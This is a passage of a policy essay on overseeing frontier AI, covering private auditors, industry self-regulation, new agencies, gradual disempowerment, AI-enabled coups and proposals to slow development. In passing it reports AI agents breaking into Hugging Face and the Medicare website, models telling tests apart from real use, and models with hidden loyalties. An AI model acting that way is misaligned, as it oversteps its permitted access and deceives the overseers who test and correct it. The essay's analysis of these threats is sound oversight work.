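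Agencies may already be adopting AI too fast in some places. US rules require them to give details of testing, monitoring and appeals for AI that is the main basis for important decisions. Brookings found that more than 85% of such systems in use in 2025 lacked some of this information. An oversight body with gaps like these in its own records would have trouble criticising a company for the same gaps.

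### Private auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets. A government would decide what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of a given harm, and approve private firms to achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these firms. The firms would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking AI companies, and the government would withdraw its approval from any that did poor work.

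Private firms can pay inspectors salaries that governments can't, so using them adds competence and capacity. The existing public body would keep its authority but inspect the private inspectors instead of the AI companies. The FAA did something similar when it delegated work to Boeing's employees, but inspectors at independent firms would not be employed by the company they inspect.

They would still have it as a customer. Suppose a lenient report wins an auditor a $5 million contract, and losing government approval would cost the auditor $40 million in future business. If the government rechecks a fraction $q$ of reports and always recognises a lenient one, leniency pays whenever

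$$40q < 5, \quad\text{or}\quad q < 12.5\%$$

So the public body has to repeat at least one audit in eight, and it needs specialists good enough to catch a skilled auditor. Private auditing reduces but does not eliminate a government's need for experts.

Illinois and California are about to try versions of this. An Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire independent auditors. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that California will soon start to approve and supervise the organisations that verify AI risks. California's version is closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea because the state decides who may do the checking. Neither law has operated long enough to produce results.

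In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organisations, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators' access will depend on the companies' consent, as METR's did at Anthropic, unless a law gives them a right to stay and to report to a regulator.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on the safety of frontier models. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and a committee of independent board members oversees the results.

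The accord creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, or ask for an audit so narrow that it leaves out the main dangers. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but her reading of the accord matches the others.

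On 3 December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor may therefore start a month before the company has settled the standards that the audit is supposed to test. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

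The accord could still be useful, because companies that build a monitoring system for it will be better prepared if Congress later requires one. For now, though, the public will learn only what the companies choose to publish. Officials also kept the framework for reviewing frontier models under Trump's June order confidential, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged him to release it.

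### An industry body like FINRA

A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for the companies in its own industry. The usual model for one in AI is FINRA, a private organisation that charges stockbrokers fees, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund it, but most of its board would be independent experts. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Later that week, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating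 Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

By September, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, as it confirmed in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They had originally wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

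Critics think this leaves out the laws and government supervision that FINRA depends on. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA can function only because it enforces nearly a century of federal securities law under the SEC's supervision, and that courts have tied its legitimacy to that supervision. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, similarly argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) that self-regulation can be part of AI regulation but not all of it. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, doubts that FINRA polices stockbrokers adequately even under the SEC's supervision.

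The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* is more favourable to the idea but lists problems that FINRA has never had to solve. Testing a frontier model could produce military secrets, and a body that held unreleased models from every leading company would be a prime target for spies. Allied governments might not accept the verdicts of an American body that American companies pay for. The Council considers the closest comparison to be credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose investments they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

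Its remedy is to let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep their money from going to the people who decide what counts as safe. This looks like a practical compromise, since equipment is expensive and a paying company would most want influence over the definition of "safe."

A voluntary industry body could probably improve competence sooner than a legislature could, because its members already employ the experts. But it would have no power over a company that refused to join or left after a bad result, and it could give lawmakers an excuse to do nothing.

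### A new agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. They compare American technology policy to software that programmers have patched for years instead of rebuilding. Each time the government uses an old law for a purpose it was not written for, it adds to what they call "regulatory debt" and makes the next problem harder to solve. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 is one example. The new agency would require safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data.

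Amodei has argued for something narrower, a federal agency like the FAA that could block unsafe models. Such an agency would be quicker to design and take less work away from existing bodies. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that laws aimed at a few frontier companies may be necessary now, but think these laws will not address the same companies' power over data, cloud computing and search.

A new agency can take over the function of the old one without keeping its structure. Congress can give it suitable powers, rights to information and protected funding from the start, without working around an old mandate. Its staff have no old routines to defend. But it has to hire from the same small group of specialists as everyone else, and it may be weaker than the body it replaces until it has hired them.

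The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows both the appeal and the risk of creating a new agency. Congress created it in July 2010, after several older agencies had failed to stop reckless mortgage lending, and transferred powers to it from seven of them. It opened a year later but could not use all its powers over nonbank lenders until it had a director, which a Senate dispute delayed until January 2012. By its own count, it then obtained over $20 billion for consumers. In February 2025 a new acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work. The bureau kept its legal powers, but its independence had depended on who was president.

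A short disruption can have long effects. Suppose an old agency receives and decides 100 cases a month. While its work moves to a new agency, output falls by 30% for a year, which leaves a backlog of 360 cases. If the new agency can decide 110 cases a month, it needs three years to clear the backlog. In a fast-moving field, new demands may arrive before it finishes. Keeping the old agency open until the new one is ready would prevent some of the backlog, but the government would have to pay for both.

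The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* describes a bill in Congress that would make a transfer of this kind in finance, moving FINRA's rule-making, inspections and enforcement to the SEC. FINRA carries out thousands of examinations a year and pays for them with industry fees, while the SEC relies on Congress for its budget and lost hundreds of employees in 2025. Experts doubt that the SEC could take on the work without losing specialised knowledge.

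A new AI agency also faces political resistance. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. A White House policy framework from earlier in 2026 favours innovation without new regulatory bodies, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

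Britain has at least 13 regulators that deal with AI, and a new agency might close gaps between them. A new agency makes less sense where an existing body already has the right mandate and mainly lacks money. Britain's equality regulator, for example, would need £9 million more to recover its old spending power, and closing it would not provide that money.

### Combining the strategies

The table compares the six strategies, with private auditing and self-regulation in one row.

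| Strategy | Legal authority | Access to information | Competence | Capacity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, specialists and computing | No change | No change | Improves if specialists stay | Improves | Depends on who pays |
| General law with updatable rules | Improves | Improves if it includes reporting duties | No change | No change | At risk if industry writes the codes |
| Technical unit inside the old body | No change | No change | Improves for the cases it sees | Improves slightly | No change |
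| Use of AI by overseers | No change | Makes existing records easier to search | Improves somewhat | Improves | At risk if AI companies supply the tools |
| Private auditors and self-regulation | Needs a law | Improves, but only by consent unless a law requires it | Improves | Improves | Weak if companies choose and pay the auditors |
| New agency | Improves if lawmakers grant the powers | Improves if lawmakers grant the right | Improves slowly | Falls at first | Can improve, but politics may reverse it |

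An agency can often hire specialists, give them their own unit and buy AI tools without waiting for a new law. But even together, these steps don't change the agency's legal authority or access to information. Britain's AI Security Institute is in roughly this position.

The opposite problem is a good law without enough staff or expertise to enforce it, which is closer to the situation of the EU's AI Office. Private auditors could provide much of what is missing, but their independence from the companies they audit would then be the main weakness. To protect that independence, the public body could choose the auditors itself, pay them from a compulsory charge on AI companies and recheck some of their work.

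The smallest combination that addresses every column is probably an updatable law with strong reporting duties, plus secure public funding for specialists. The law would have to fix the funding for several years at a time, so that neither the companies nor a minister could cut it after an unwelcome decision. Most governments could do this through an existing body. Part of the competence column would still be empty, because nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

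## Could oversight bodies still work if AI surpassed their own experts?

Money and new powers help an agency whose experts can understand a company's technology, given enough time and data. AI may eventually do work that no human expert can follow. Even then, oversight might be possible, because judges, legislators and company boards already supervise people who know far more than they do. For example, a judge with no medical training can decide whether a surgeon was negligent.

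*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces how American government learned to oversee experts who knew more than its judges and legislators. In 1871 a speeding train hit a stationary one near Boston and killed 29 people, and an investigation found that the railway had broken no existing law. Judges and legislators also could not work out fair freight rates, so they left such questions to expert commissions. By 1913 the Supreme Court had settled on a compromise. Judges would not redo a commission's analysis, but they would check that the commission had followed fair procedures and that its written record contained enough evidence.

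A drawback of this compromise is that judges can confirm that officials followed the right steps without learning whether they reached the right answer. While the Supreme Court was deliberating on a 1984 air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Officials respond to this kind of review by writing longer records to survive a lawsuit. Caputo's example is a recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page introduction.

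### What less expert overseers rely on

Requiring developers to prove that their products are safe puts the work on whoever knows most about them. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide, could do so because the company hadn't shown that the drug was safe. She didn't have to discover what it did to unborn children. This approach works if the makers of safe products can prove that they are safe. A drug company can run a trial, and a drug doesn't act differently when it is being tested, but frontier models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If nobody can prove that any advanced model is safe, the regulator has to block them all or accept weaker evidence, and it will probably come under heavy pressure to accept it.

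Courts also rely on rival experts. Each side in a lawsuit hires one, and each expert has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the argument. This fails if both experts have the same blind spot. Once people can no longer keep up, the rival expert would have to be another AI system. If each of two AI reviewers misses a fraction $p$ of serious faults, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

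$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 1% of faults. That share rises to 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. It reaches 10% for two copies of one model that fail in exactly the same cases, so the second copy adds nothing. Nobody knows the correlation for models from different companies, but it is probably well above zero, since the companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods.

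Auditing depends on work being easier to check than to do, as when an accountant spends a few weeks checking a company's books for the year. Some AI work is very easy to check. A computer can verify every line of a formal mathematical proof, however an AI system found it. A plan for reforming a country's banks has no equivalent test, and its faults may take ten years to appear. Overseers could therefore rely on an AI system's proofs long before they could rely on its policy advice.

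Liability requires no expertise in advance, because a court acts after the harm, by making the responsible company pay. But someone has to notice the harm, which nobody in Australia did after the Medicare breach, and the company has to be able to pay. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a company worth $100 billion caused $300 billion of damage, a court could recover at most a third of it, so the company would have too little reason to prevent the rest.

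All this depends on what Rost calls "cognitive comparability", the ability of overseers to independently evaluate what they oversee. He expects its loss to do the most damage where an overseer has to follow the reasoning it reviews, and less where the overseer can intervene from outside. That seems right for these four devices, since a court can award damages without understanding the system that caused the harm. By Rost's own test, it would count against his hypothesis if accountability stayed strong over very capable systems.

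### If institutions no longer need people

An oversight body might also lose its political support. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they cannot run without them. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Governments, economies and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
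2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. AI could do most of that work more cheaply, and organisations that insist on using people will lose to those that don't.
4. Governments and companies will then have less reason to care what people want.
5. Losing influence in one place makes it harder to keep elsewhere, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion.

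They conclude that humanity could lose control of its institutions gradually and permanently, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

The dependence in the second premise is large. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If a government got 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a strike that halved the country's wages for a month would cost it 30% of that month's revenue. If AI profits later supplied nearly all its revenue and wages only 5%, the same strike would cost it 2.5%. Legislators could then let a regulator decay without much fear of the people it protects.

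Kulveit and colleagues admit that this dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen it disappear. Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Norway gets a large share of its public revenue from oil and gas, and its elections and courts still work. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its people to work. The example suggests that well-established institutions can outlast a change in where the government's money comes from, at least for some decades.

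The last step, from losing influence to losing it permanently, has the least support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating decisions doesn't make the loss permanent, since people may keep the right to take them back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That progress may be interrupted, because chip factories and power stations also rely on working courts and governments.

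The argument would look much weaker if wages fell to a small share of a country's income and its parliament kept passing laws that AI companies disliked. No country has yet come near that situation, so the argument rests on reasoning about incentives.

### Officials who can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a quicker way to lose oversight, in which one person or a small group uses AI to take power. In their own summary, *AI-enabled coups*, they name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the likeliest to try, and they think it could happen even in established democracies. The part of the argument that concerns officials is short:

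1. Even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government.
2. These people can refuse an order, so a leader needs the cooperation of many of them.
3. AI systems could replace them and be loyal only to the leader.

It follows that a leader with an AI workforce could do things that human staff would have stopped.

Officials who refuse an order can make a difference even when they fail to stop it. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. A third official obeyed, but public outcry led the government to appoint a new prosecutor within two weeks.

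Numbers help as well. If an unlawful order has to pass through 50 officials, and each has only a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

Fifty copies of one AI model would all tend to make the same choice, so the chance might stay near 5%. The 92% figure for real officials is too high, because they also influence each other. But if the developer had trained the model to refuse unlawful orders and the leader could not change it, all 50 copies would refuse. Much therefore depends on who can alter the model. Davidson and colleagues also warn that models could have hidden loyalties that are hard to detect, so an agency might buy a model it believes is obedient when the model actually serves someone else.

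In the United States this check is weakening for other reasons too. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended a roughly 90-year-old rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo adds that the administration has made some career officials easier to dismiss. Officials can still refuse an order, but the president can replace them sooner.

A government could test Davidson and colleagues' argument by giving AI systems a large share of official work and letting outsiders check whether the systems obey unlawful orders from the top. If the systems kept refusing, and nobody in office could turn off the refusals, replacing officials with AI would be less dangerous than the argument implies.

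### Is there time to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree that AI will transform society so quickly. In a 2025 essay they called AI a "normal technology". Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they meant a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet, not an unimportant one. Such technologies spread slowly because companies have to test them, retrain staff and rearrange their work. If AI takes decades to spread, legislatures and regulators have time to learn from early mistakes.

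Slow adoption of AI gives a country time to deal with job losses or with hospitals that depend too heavily on AI, but it does much less about a dangerous system that is still in the laboratory. In 2026, AI was still far from running most regulators or public services, yet agents from OpenAI's own tests and internal work broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare website. Slow adoption by everyone else gave no protection against them.

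Institutions also have to use the time they get. The bill on safety tests that Lori Trahan helped draft in April still had no vote in sight five months later. The Indian Express quotes Sean Ó Heigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who sits on an EU advisory board on AI, as saying "there are no adults in this room".

In his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added a condition to his view, calling the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He also said he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Amodei thinks this process has drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer of 2026. The measurements from Anthropic and OpenAI support different conclusions, so they don't settle whether it has.

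The condition makes the view more sensible but also harder to refute, unless its supporters say in advance what would count as a discontinuity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to people who changed their minds after one disappointing model, GPT-5, and the same objection applies to changing one's mind after one impressive model. A fairer test is how long organisations take to hand over important work once AI can do it. If banks, hospitals and ministries handed it over within a year or two, the comparison with electricity would fail.

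### AI as a checker of public decisions

Caputo is more hopeful about using AI in oversight. American agencies make millions of individual decisions a year, and nobody outside the agency looks at most of them. An AI reviewer could read them all and send the unusual ones to a person. It might make mistakes, but most of these decisions would otherwise get no outside review.

How much AI could help depends on the kind of decision. In routine cases, such as deciding whether an applicant meets the legal definition of disability, an AI system can compare the facts with the rule and explain the result. With a technical rule, such as an air quality limit, it could help a judge find the assumptions behind the agency's conclusion, but it cannot remove scientific uncertainty. Other decisions depend on values, such as how much privacy to give up for security. Caputo thinks AI should only set out the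 choices in these cases, because officials could otherwise pass off a political decision as a technical one.

He would have each agency keep a file on every AI system it uses, recording its purpose, test results and versions. A large enough change to a system would count as a change to the rule it applies and would need the same public procedure. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards.

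Caputo's more ambitious hope is that overseers could go back to checking whether a decision was right. That requires reliable ways to make an AI system pursue the goals the law sets (alignment), to see what actually drove its decision (interpretability) and to have AI systems check each other without adding errors (scalable oversight). He says all three are at an early stage and may never become good enough.

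The cost of checking also has to grow more slowly than the complexity of what officials do. If complexity is $x$ and the cost is proportional to $x^a$, then $a$ has to be below 1. A hundredfold rise in complexity makes checking 10 times as expensive if $a = 0.5$, but 100 times as expensive if $a = 1$. Caputo accepts that if $a$ turns out to be 1 for audits, his proposal fails and the new files just add paperwork.

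An audit can mislead because an AI system may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision, and a tired caseworker may approve whatever it recommends. Caputo suggests counting how often each official overrules the system, since someone who never does is probably not checking.

The case that oversight bodies could still work is good for routine public decisions, because almost any competent check is better than none. It is much weaker for frontier models, where the checker would be another AI system whose reliability nobody can yet establish.

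### Slowing AI down

AI companies could slow development if institutions cannot adapt faster. AI company employees published an open letter on pacing AI development in July 2026, and Amodei linked to it in his September essay. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling advanced AI from the weak models of the time. He argues that current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

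*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a law. According to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026), these would involve risk assessments, independent tests with a government power to block unsafe models, evaluators inside the companies, safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports in *Anthropic* (2026) that regulators could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction under control.

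A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each model with the help of the last one. A 90-day wait stretches each round to 210 days. If AI later cut the work to 10 days, the company could get through 36 rounds in a year with no wait, but only three or four with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, since the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

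Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which adds only 12% to a 120-day round. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. However, the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released two new frontier models in November, and that both it and OpenAI say they plan to slow this work rather than stop it.

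Outsiders would also need to verify that a company had slowed down. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports most of the principles, says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little.

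President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown in September. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI. If American companies waited while China kept going, they could lose their lead and the world might be no safer. Amodei takes this risk seriously and wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Trump's objection would be much weaker if Chinese developers failed to catch up during an American delay, or if both governments accepted a limit that each could verify.

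Without a national AI regulator, which Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposes, nobody could enforce a waiting period on a company that ignored it. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could hold back new abilities from public release. Withholding them would not prevent accidents in internal use, and it would leave outsiders knowing even less about what the best models can do.

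Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei calls a pause or ban "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the technology could bring great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain that last belief, or say whether he would want a pause that included every country. The belief would be hard to defend if incidents like the Hugging Face attack continued at companies that had adopted his five principles.

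No proposed slowdown would let legislatures keep pace with AI. Congress took 26 months to respond to the first 737 MAX crash. Over that time, METR's time horizon would grow about 90-fold if it doubled every four months, and about 4.5-fold if companies slowed down enough for it to double once a year. Limiting it to one doubling over those 26 months would mean slowing progress to less than a sixth of the four-month pace.

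A slower pace would help bodies that already have powers and staff much more than those still waiting for a law. A testing institute that needs two weeks per model could use a 90-day wait to look for faults and then check the repairs. If evaluators had 90 days for each model over a year and still could not determine what the models could do, their main problem was not a lack of time.
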